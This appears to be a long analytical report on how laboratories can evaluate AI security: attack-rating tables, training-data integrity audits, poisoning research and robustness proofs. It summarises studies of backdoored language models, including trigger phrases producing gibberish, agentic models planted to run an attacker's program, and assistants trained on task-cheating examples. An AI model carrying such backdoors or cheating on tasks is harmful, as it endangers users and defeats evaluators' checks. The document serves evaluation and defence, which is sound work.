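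### Should evaluators attack the model?

Specialists disagree about how to do the vulnerability analysis. Some want laboratories to attack the model itself, with altered inputs or poisoned data. Others think ordinary penetration testing is enough if it concentrates on the AI-specific parts of the system.

The ISO/IEC 25959 project is developing a points table like the one above for attacks on deep neural networks. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a page from the British standards body BSI Group (unrelated to Germany's BSI), describes a table for image recognition. Possible uses include face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance.

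The best argument for this approach is that many attacks on a trained model bypass everything a conventional tester would try to break into. The person with the patterned glasses only has to stand in front of the camera, and the door opens even if the network is secure, the parameter file is encrypted and every password is strong. Only a test with such glasses, or with a simulation of them, would reveal the problem. Rating the effort also fits the Common Criteria well, because a laboratory can report that the attacks it tried needed at least a month of an expert's time, even though it cannot show that a face matcher resists every possible attack.

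ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a summary of a talk by one of the project's editors, adds that if a reliable scale exists, evaluators can match the strictness of an evaluation to the attacks a product has to withstand. For example, an office door might need to resist a printed photograph, and a vault might need to resist an expert with a stolen model.

The ratings go out of date quickly, as the free online tool showed, and laboratories need staff who understand attacks on neural networks and keep up with the research. The table may also be hard to apply to other kinds of AI. The editor's talk includes large language models and AI agents among the threats the team is considering, but the official scope centres on image recognition. An attacker can manipulate a chatbot just by typing, so the equipment and access required would be poor measures of the attack's difficulty.

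Eight national standards bodies supported the project, and its eight editors come from China, Korea, Japan and the US. According to DIN, the project started on 18 September 2025. It is slightly ahead of ISO/IEC 26160. ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959* lists it as reaching stage 20.60, the end of a round of comments on a working draft, on 25 February 2026. The editors are still developing attack scenarios and may later propose a separate project to try the ratings on a sample target of evaluation, so nobody yet knows whether two laboratories would give the same attack similar scores.

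*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) takes the other approach. It describes a modular protection profile that its presenters developed for machine learning systems of any kind. Modular profiles under the Common Criteria usually combine a common core with additions for particular types of product. The presentation proposes a vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, which it contrasts with evaluations that focus on exploiting the model. It takes its list of AI-specific assets from prEN 18282, the draft European standard for high-risk AI systems.

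For the face matcher, the assets would probably include the parameter file, the training photographs and the stored photographs of employees. A tester might try to copy the parameters from the door controller, or to replace an employee's stored photograph with the attacker's. If the replacement works, the door opens for the attacker every time, and the attacker doesn't need special glasses.

The strongest argument for the protection profile is that attackers usually choose the easiest route, and breaking into a badly protected server is often easier than designing an attack on a neural network. Testing laboratories already have the necessary skills. A single profile would spare experts from writing a new one for each type of model, and it could remain useful when developers change their methods. Because the profile uses the assets in prEN 18282, an evaluation against it could help a provider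 prepare for the AI Act.

In return, its supporters accept that a product may pass even though its model is easy to fool. Suppose one face matcher has excellent access controls but unlocks for 40% of people who wear patterned glasses. Another resists the glasses but accepts software updates from anyone, so an attacker can replace its model. Conventional penetration testing would find the second product's flaw but probably miss the first's. A test of the model alone would do the opposite. The profile could close part of this gap by treating the correctness of the model's answers as an asset, but the laboratory would then need a method for attacking the model, such as the one under development in ISO/IEC 25959.

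Laboratories could do both kinds of test. ICCC's *Panel*, the summary of a 2026 discussion, mentions ISO/IEC 26160 and ISO/IEC 25959 together as emerging standards for the challenges of AI. An evaluator could use the notes from one to decide when to attack the model and the table from the other to rate the results. The disagreement would still matter for cheaper evaluations, where a laboratory might have two weeks and need to choose one kind of test.

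### The component and the system around it

A related dilemma came up at ENISA's 2023 conference. General security frameworks do not cover the model, and frameworks for models alone leave out the system around it. Von Twickel's survey of rules for cars contains examples of both. He found that important regulations and standards largely lacked features specific to AI. The UN's rules on car cybersecurity, for instance, focus on organisational processes. Other documents deal with the robustness of neural networks or the performance of classifiers, but a traffic sign classifier's score does not measure how the car behaves after the classifier misreads a sign.

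*Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, 2022) describes BSI's approach of working from the whole system down to the model. Evaluators would assess the risks of a complete technical system, such as a vehicle, and use them to derive requirements for each AI component. They would then test the components and combine the results into a judgement about the system. Von Twickel's team likewise wrote some of its roughly 50 requirements for entire systems and others for the AI inside them.

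The office door shows how the calculation could go. Suppose the building's owner accepts that 1 in 500 attacks with a stolen badge and a disguise may succeed. The door also has a liveness detector, which checks that the camera sees a real face instead of a picture or a mask, and it stops 95% of these attacks. The face matcher then only has to deal with the remaining 5%, and the highest share of them that it may accept is:

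(1/500) / 0.05 = 0.04, or 4%

Without the detector, the limit would be 0.2%, so the same model could pass in one building and fail in another. This is a good reason to evaluate the model together with the building where it is used.

But the 4% limit has to apply to the attacks that get past the liveness detector, and a mask realistic enough to do that may also be good at fooling the face matcher. A laboratory that tests the matcher on ordinary disguises could measure a 4% success rate and pass it, even if the matcher accepts 50% of the masks that fool the detector. The overall success rate would then be 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, more than 12 times what the owner accepted. So evaluators who combine separate results also need to attack the two components together.

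The European Commission's Joint Research Centre took a similar position in its 2023 guidance on the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. It emphasised that the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole rather than directly to each model inside it. A provider can therefore compensate for some of a model's weaknesses elsewhere in the system. The centre called for a risk assessment of the whole system and a combination of established security practices and AI-specific controls. It also warned that techniques for securing models still had serious limits, so compensation may not be enough for every use.

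In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention is shifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" when it should shift the other way. Their argument works well for an office door, where the owner can add a guard or a second lock. It is harder to apply when the surrounding system also relies on AI to understand what is happening. For example, a liveness detector is usually a trained model too, so an evaluator still has to establish its 95% figure.

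BSI hoped to turn its approach into general criteria and a matching manual, called TAISEC and TAISEM. The names resemble ITSEC and ITSEM, the European criteria and manual that preceded the Common Criteria. Loevenich wanted evaluators to be able to use them for self-assessments, attestations and certificates. The partners he listed included large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. BSI's latest proposal, the A5 draft that usd reported on, relies on attestation instead of product evaluation.

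BSI also still wants to reform product certification. According to ICCC's *Certification Strategy of the Federal Office for Information Security* (2026), BSI thinks certification has to become much faster and more responsive, because developers now release software continuously and will use more AI to write it. But learned components make evaluation slower. To evaluate a face recognition system for one office door, a laboratory might have to run 360,000 comparisons, attack the face matcher and the liveness detector separately, and then attack them together, all before the developer releases the next version.

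## Can an evaluator verify the integrity of training data?

The tests on the face matcher all start with a finished component. They would probably miss a backdoor, because the component behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and usually only the attacker knows the trigger. An evaluator could look for the problem earlier, in the training data. Most of the criteria described so far include data requirements, but these often mix up three different properties.

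### Integrity, provenance and quality

Data has integrity if nobody has altered it since a certain point. Its provenance is where it came from, and its quality is how well it suits the task. Road sign photographs taken only in summer, for example, could be unaltered and fully documented but still of poor quality for winter driving.

An evaluator needs separate checks for the accuracy, credibility, traceability and confidentiality of training data, though lists of criteria often put these properties under one heading. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data quality management guidebook*, for example, lists all four as characteristics of data quality.

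A checksum, such as the hash that ETSI requires for published model components, can establish integrity. If a developer hashes 50,000 photographs on the day they arrive, an auditor can recalculate the hash a year later. A match means that the photographs have not changed, but it does not show what was in them on the first day.

A signed record helps an auditor check where training data came from. For example, a supplier might state that it collected its photographs from 300 websites in March and add a digital signature. The auditor can then confirm that someone with the supplier's key signed the statement and that nobody has edited it since. But the statement could still be false, and even a true one may not show who uploaded the photographs to those websites or why.

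Inspection is the main way to check the quality of training data. A person or program looking through road photographs and their labels, for example, may find stop signs labelled as speed limits or notice that no photograph shows snow. But Bezombes and colleagues warn that datasets can be too large to check by hand.

None of these checks shows that the data was clean when the supplier collected it. If an attacker uploaded 250 poisoned photographs before then, the hash will still match, the signature will still be valid, and the inspector may not look at any of the 250.

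### AIC4's ten data criteria

The table follows Mock and colleagues' summary of AIC4's data quality and data management criteria and adds examples of what an auditor of the road sign classifier might see.

| Criterion | What the provider must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality requirements for development | Define what the training data and its labels must be like | A rule that each type of sign needs 500 photographs and that at most 1% of labels may be wrong |
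| Quality requirements for operation | Define requirements for data the service receives in use, and tell users if they supply it | Published limits on image size and format |
| Quality assessment | Check data against the requirements, including during operation | Dated reports and a list of corrections |
| Data selection | Apply the requirements when choosing data | A list of rejected datasets, with reasons |
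| Data annotation | Make sure labels are accurate enough | Instructions for labellers, and how often two of them disagree |
| Preparation of training, validation and test data | Divide the data in a way that suits the application | The program that divides it, and counts for each sign and season |
| Data management framework | Set rules for acquiring, distributing, storing and processing data | The policy and the names of those responsible |
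| Data access management (DM-02) | Control who can access data | Access rights, managers' approvals and logs |
| Traceability of sources | Document where data came from | A register of websites and suppliers, with dates |
| Credibility of sources | Assess how far the data can be trusted | A written assessment of each supplier |

DM-02 is the easiest of these to audit, and auditors have done this kind of work for decades. For a Type 2 report, the auditor could choose 25 people who are allowed to change the photographs, ask for the approval behind each permission, and compare the list with the logs. If someone left the company in June, the auditor can check when their account was closed.

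But BSI says these requirements are meant to prevent security violations of the data within an organisation. DM-02 might stop a dismissed employee from changing labels, but it doesn't stop a stranger from uploading photographs to a public website, because the stranger doesn't need an account with the provider to do that.

Mock and colleagues say that the credibility criterion relates especially to confidentiality and integrity, which the provider protects with measures such as access authorisation and encryption. Encrypting a photograph does not undo poisoning that happened before the provider received it. To assess the stranger who uploaded it, the provider would have to examine how the website decides who can upload, and many websites let anyone do so.

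BSI has since published QUAIDAL, a separate catalogue on training data quality. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI methodological guidelines on data quality in AI systems presented*, it is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems, and development teams can select the parts they need. heise online's *Data quality* describes QUAIDAL as mainly concerned with documentation and data management, so an auditor using it would probably still see mostly records.

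### Is poisoning just data manipulation?

If poisoning is a form of data manipulation, as Bezombes and colleagues argue, existing controls already address part of the problem. They also recommend tools that check where data came from and whether anyone changed it on the way.

How well this argument holds depends on where the poison enters. If someone breaks into the developer's storage and swaps labels, ordinary access controls and hashes are the right defence. If the poison was already on a website when the developer copied it, nobody has manipulated the developer's data.

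The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) treats training data as a critical part of the AI supply chain, and quotes a definition of data security that covers protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". Like other common definitions, it doesn't cover someone who posts a misleading picture on their own website, where a developer may later collect it for training, because they are authorized to post there.

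Tools that verify sources need good records, but Bezombes and colleagues found that the lineage of data and models (their full history of sources, copies and alterations) was largely unaddressed. According to a report published by StandICT.eu, suitable data is often scarce, which pushes developers towards less suitable sources.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of training data the attacker controls. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

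Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and random words. If the attack works, the model produces gibberish when a prompt contains the trigger and writes normally otherwise.

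The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

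A data criterion that limits the percentage of suspicious text can give different results for the same attack, depending on the model's size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. With a limit of 0.001%, the attack would violate the criterion only for the smaller model.

Percentages make more sense for data that lowers a model's quality in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a certain share of the tokens. They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

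Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and ε is the corrupted share of the training data. C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Δ approaches zero as ε does. A provider that keeps the corrupted share low therefore protects the model's average performance, but it could still miss a backdoor.

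An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimates that each attempt to plant a comment on a public web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the text into a finished training dataset. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would need to try about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). The researchers think automated commenting could reach that many. They also found that the planted text did not make documents score worse on the filters developers use to remove low-quality pages.

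The experiments by Souly and colleagues have limits. The models they used are small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. In some of their tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### The odds of finding one

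An auditor might try to check the data by reading a random sample. For the largest of these models, 260 billion tokens would be about 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. If 250 of them are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)^n

| Documents in the sample | Chance of at least one poisoned document |
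|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% |
| 3,100,000 | 95% |

Reading 3.1 million documents at one minute each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. A reader who recognises only half of the poisoned documents would need a sample twice as large.

Sampling works much better on the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. If 250 out of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,200 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and an auditor could read that many in a week.

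A program could check all 260 million documents, but the evaluator has to specify what it should look for. The random words in this experiment would be fairly easy to detect. More careful attackers can avoid such obvious signs, and Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### When clean data makes poison work

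Reading a sample and screening every document both depend on an evaluator being able to judge a piece of data on its own. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where this fails, because poisoned data that had almost no effect alone created a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The results contained only numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. Then they trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned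 Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training does not explain the result, because the model still gave no German answers when the researchers trained it on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. Even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so either could account for the hidden German tendency, and training mostly links it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the tendency. That leaves the name as the better explanation, so the model learns to react to it. They express this in a simple formula:

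L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor, n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Both L and q range from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

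An experiment with a small image classifier is closer to the road sign example. The researchers took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled higher digits, the classifier misread 9.8% of new patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

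The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, but was weaker. The researchers used examples of an AI assistant cheating on tasks after a prompt had told it that only the grade mattered. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of test questions before training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. After training on a dataset of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean, the figure was 15.7%.

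These findings create two problems for an auditor. In the German experiment, a random sample of 100 lists from the mixture would have a 99% chance of including a poisoned one, but the auditor would see only numbers. A more thorough auditor might train a test model on a supplier's dataset, but the test could find nothing and the backdoor could appear later, when the provider combines that dataset with its own clean data. Testing a model trained on the complete mixture would be better, although the tester would still have to include the trigger in a prompt.

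This can be reconciled with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. Their models always had some clean data to learn from, and Clarke and colleagues see the biggest difference when there is little or none. The newer results also come from small models and from poison that the researchers made themselves. In the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. They suggest that developers could remove or standardise features that identify a source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this defence.

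### Models bought from others

Many providers don't have all of their model's training data, because they fine-tune a model that another company has already trained. The developer of the road sign classifier might buy a general image model trained on 100 million pictures, then fine-tune it on its own 50,000 photographs. It can show an AIC4 auditor the labels, sources and access logs for its own photographs, but not for the 100 million pictures, which it has never seen.

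Bezombes and colleagues say that reused components increase risk. According to Mock and colleagues, a proper assessment requires access to the component itself, which a provider may not get if it only rents the model as a cloud service. Even access to the model does not by itself give an evaluator access to its training data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider's own clean training removes a backdoor from language models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned tokens trained the models to download and run an attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. The researchers then trained each model in three further stages on clean data.

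The backdoor survived. The researchers gave the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 32 tries at each test request containing a trigger path, and it produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was instead a string of rare characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. With the number of poisoned documents reduced to 2,500, the rare string still worked for 1.4% of requests, though the researchers ran this test only once.

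Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and none of them produced the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. The most effective poison was also the hardest to filter. Documents that mentioned the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, led to the 92.7% result, while imitation conversations that showed the attack directly reached 3.2%.

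A matching hash would only show that the data had not changed in transit, including any backdoor already in it, but auditors can also look at how the provider chose its supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells them to confirm that audit planning includes due diligence on the companies that supply models. For audits of the model supplier itself, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* suggests reviewing data-handling controls and any reports from other auditors. This is sensible, but it can produce a chain in which each auditor relies on the previous one, and the first may have checked that the supplier keeps a register of websites without anyone having checked the images.

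Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what a model can do, for example by having a person approve risky commands. Having a car compare road signs with a map applies the same idea. These measures can help against an undiscovered backdoor, but they are relevant to evaluating the whole system and are not evidence about the data.

A data criterion could still set a test that an auditor can run. The auditor could pick one website from the provider's register and give the provider two days to list every photograph that came from it, every altered copy, and every model trained on them. The auditor could also recalculate the hashes taken when the data arrived. Passing would show that the data has not changed since it arrived and that the provider could remove a poisoned source and retrain. An audit report should not claim that the data is free of poison, because the test does not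 show this. If the provider bought the model, only the supplier could pass the test, so the provider would need a contract that requires the supplier to take it.

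## Can model robustness be written as a testable requirement?

An auditor can't rule out poisoned training data, so an evaluator also has to look at how the finished model behaves under attack. Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone or something disturbs its inputs.

AIC4 addresses robustness by requiring the provider's risk management to cover AI-specific attacks, countermeasures and the remaining risk. BSI also expects the audit report to describe for customers the form of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it and its limitations. A report on the road sign classifier might state that it tolerates small changes in brightness, that the provider checked this on 5,000 photographs, and that nobody tested it on signs with stickers.

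BSI does not specify how an auditor should confirm the first of these statements. As with explainability, BSI leaves open how far anyone can audit robustness, because many fundamental research questions about it are still unanswered.

### What the requirement has to state

A laboratory cannot test a requirement that says only "the classifier must be robust". In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a robustness claim has to identify the model or system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should do so, and the result that counts as good enough. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

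The conditions specified in a robustness requirement matter most, because evidence that a model is robust to one kind of change does not show that it is robust to others. A classifier that identifies road signs correctly in fog may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a sign. As evidence of robustness to attacks, an evaluator could ask for a mathematical proof, a statistical guarantee or a measured attack success rate.

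### Proofs about one photograph

A formal local guarantee states that the model's output stays the same for every input within a distance ε (epsilon) of a given one. For a model f and a photograph x, this means:

f(x′) = f(x) for every photograph x′ in which each colour value differs from that in x by at most ε

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to two steps, which hardly anyone would notice. Even a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10^2,000 such variants. A proof covers all of them, which no laboratory could do by testing.

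To find a proof, a program calculates with ranges of pixel values instead of single photographs. Suppose a toy classifier looks at two pixels, a and b, and reports a stop sign whenever 2a − b is above zero. For a photograph with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.7. If ε is 0.1, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.6, so the result can't fall below 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the classifier reports a stop sign for every photograph in the range. If ε is 0.3, the result can fall to 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the photograph with a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 is a counterexample.

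In a real network, the ranges grow wider with each layer because the program does not track which values can occur together. It may calculate that the result could fall below zero when no photograph makes it do so. The program then splits the range into smaller parts and checks each one, which can take a very long time. That is why ISO (2023), in its standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

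*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in an annual contest for these programs. One set of tasks comes from image classifiers that a researcher trained to make proofs easier. The winning program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per model. The table shows four of the six models.

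| Model and permitted change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved stable | No result in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 types of object, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Same task, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 10 types of object, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 200 types of object, ε = 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

A requirement such as "at least 65% of test images must be correct and stable at ε = 2/255" is precise, and any laboratory with the right software could check it. The first model would pass. The evaluator could not pass the second model, although it might be more robust than the first. The program ran out of time on some images, so the second model's true figure could be anywhere between 60.28% and 74.61%.

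Developers also have to give up accuracy to provide these guarantees. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the images in the 10-type dataset right, so a buyer who wanted proofs about tiny changes would have to accept many more mistakes on ordinary images.

Size is another obstacle. The contest includes tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of these tasks involve changing only a single pixel. The vision transformers proposed for the contest, a more modern type of network, were cut down to two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. The language models behind chatbots can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can currently prove comparable guarantees about them.

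Even a successful proof covers only the photographs the evaluator chose. One set of tasks in the contest uses just three photographs of German road signs for each of three classifiers. ISO lists as a drawback of local guarantees that they do not extend to other samples. A car's camera takes new photographs all the time, and a program that needs several minutes per image can't check them on the road. The guarantee also excludes stickers, because it covers only small changes to each pixel and a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot.

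Proofs can cover much more when each input has a clear meaning. Ladner and colleagues include 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. An engineer can write down how such a network should respond across ranges of inputs, and a program can try to prove that it always does. This comes close to the functional specification that image classifiers lack, but most learned components have more inputs.

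### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with much larger models. Instead of asking the model about a photograph once, the operator does the following:

1. Make many copies of the photograph and add random noise to each colour value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Let the model label every copy.
3. Use the most common label as the answer.

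Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If there are only two labels, the answer stays the same for every photograph within this distance of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a 99% chance of being below 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

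The formula assumes the worst model that could give these results. This model separates the two labels with a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the photograph straight towards it. If 99% of the noisy copies are on the right side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. Once the attacker has moved the photograph that far, half of the copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. Any other model with the same p is at least as hard to fool. If there are more than two labels, the evaluator can treat all labels except the predicted one as a single label and still get a valid radius.

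The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 1.16 / √150,528, or 0.003, which is less than one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Turning two pure red pixels yellow changes the photograph by √2, or 1.41, which is outside the guarantee.

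The evaluator can only estimate p. If the model gives the same label to all of 688 noisy copies, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, since 0.99^688 is about 0.001. Doing this for 10,000 photographs means running the model almost 7 million times, which takes a lot of computing but is feasible. The number of runs does not depend on how many parameters the model has, and the evaluator needs only the model's answers.

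The guarantee applies to the vote, though, not to the model on its own. To benefit from it, the car would have to label hundreds of noisy copies of every camera image. If a developer had the vote evaluated but sold the model without it, the laboratory would not have tested the product being sold. The noise also makes the signs harder to read. With σ = 0.5, it typically changes each colour value by half the range from black to white. Reducing σ to 0.1 would keep the photographs clear but also cut the radius to 0.23.

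### Counting successful attacks

An evaluator can also attack the model and count how often the attacks succeed, as in the bank's fraud test, where 12% of the altered payments got through. The requirement then needs to specify how much of the input the attacker may change, how many attempts are allowed, and what the attacker knows about the model.

Projected gradient descent is a common method of searching for changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. A program calculates, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would make a wrong answer more likely. It then changes all the values by a small step, moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range, and repeats the process. The program usually runs the search from several random starting points, because a single search can get stuck.

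An altered photograph that fools the classifier proves that the classifier is vulnerable. If the program finds none, another program still might. Ladner and colleagues even include tasks whose designers deliberately hid counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding, in order to catch programs that wrongly report a proof. The measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on how well the model does against the worst permitted changes, and the share of images with proofs is a lower limit:

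share correct and proved stable ≤ share correct under the worst changes ≤ share correct under a particular attack

If an evaluator measures 75% accuracy under attack and can prove that worst-case accuracy is at least 66%, the true worst-case accuracy is between 66% and 75%. For most large models, no such proofs are available, so the evaluator has only the upper limit from the attack test.

This approach works on a model of any size, including the largest chatbots, and with the product exactly as the customer will use it. But the result depends heavily on the tester's access. Projected gradient descent requires the model's parameters or a good copy of the model. A tester who can only send queries may record a much lower attack success rate for the same model, so the requirement has to specify the tester's level of access.

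### Why pixel distance has no counterpart for text

Measuring distance in pixel values is useful because a small enough change doesn't alter what a photograph shows. If every colour value changes by up to two steps, a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, so the evaluator knows the right answer for the whole range without looking at each altered photograph.

Text has no such distance. Changing "the applicant is now eligible" to "the applicant is not eligible" alters one letter but reverses the right answer. A sentence can also be completely rewritten without changing its meaning. Changes to text come in whole steps, since there is no word halfway between "now" and "not". ISO distinguishes domains that can be described with numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, from those with non-numerical attributes, such as the words in a sentence.

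Researchers can first convert sentences into numbers. One set of tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves recognising when users ask a chatbot whether it is a robot. The designers rephrased each question many times and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions, and the competing programs had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

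This produces a real proof, but it covers only the small classifier, which has 128 units in its hidden layer, and not the language model that produced the numbers. The same question, phrased in a way the designers didn't think of, could fall outside the box, and a question with a different meaning could fall inside it.

Smoothing has the same problem with text, because numerical noise can't be added directly to words. A developer could instead delete words at random and guarantee that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes up to a certain number of words. But a guarantee for two changed words would be little use against someone who adds a paragraph of hidden instructions to a letter. The remaining option for chatbots is to measure the attack success rate, with limits on the attacker's attempts, time or money rather than on distance.

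### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 is the 2023 standard on formal methods. ISO still lists Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026.

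The series standardises how to define and check a property more than what result a model must achieve. Two such properties are stability, or how far the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity, or how far the output varies with the input. Under ISO's draft of Part 3 (2025), an organisation first describes the conditions in which people will use the model and the disturbances it should withstand. It sets and justifies thresholds, collects suitable data, and tests the disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. For the road sign classifier, that could mean testing rain, darkness, and rain in darkness. If engineers later move the model to a car's computer that calculates with fewer digits, they should check it again.

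The draft requires the assessor to set the threshold before the assessment. This is stricter than AIC4 and should stop a laboratory from measuring 12% and then deciding that 12% is acceptable. But a developer who sets no threshold at the start of the project can still define one during development, after measuring how the model performs, and may base it on that performance instead of on what users need.

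The draft covers deliberate attacks only briefly. It defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has slightly altered the inputs to cause a mistake. An assessor can measure this as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input. The attacks the draft lists as suitable include projected gradient descent, which may take a hundred steps, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes one and usually finds far fewer mistakes. Two laboratories could follow the draft and use the same maximum change, but report very different rates for the same model by choosing different attacks. Part 3 would partly fill the gap in robustness metrics that Bezombes and colleagues found, but an evaluator would still need a profile or a contract that specifies the attack and the maximum change.

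### 3,000 tests without a failure

Suppose an evaluator adds random noise to 3,000 photographs of road signs and the classifier gets every one right. As with the face matcher, (1 − 0.001)^3,000 is about 0.05, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound holds for photographs drawn in the same way as the tests, with the same kind of noise, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who chooses the noise to cause errors.

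An attacker's changes to an image can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 150,528 colour values by a weight, either +w or −w, add up the results, and report a stop sign if the total is above zero. If random noise raises or lowers each value by ε, most of the changes cancel out, so the total typically moves by √150,528 × εw, or about 388εw. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, which moves it by 150,528εw.

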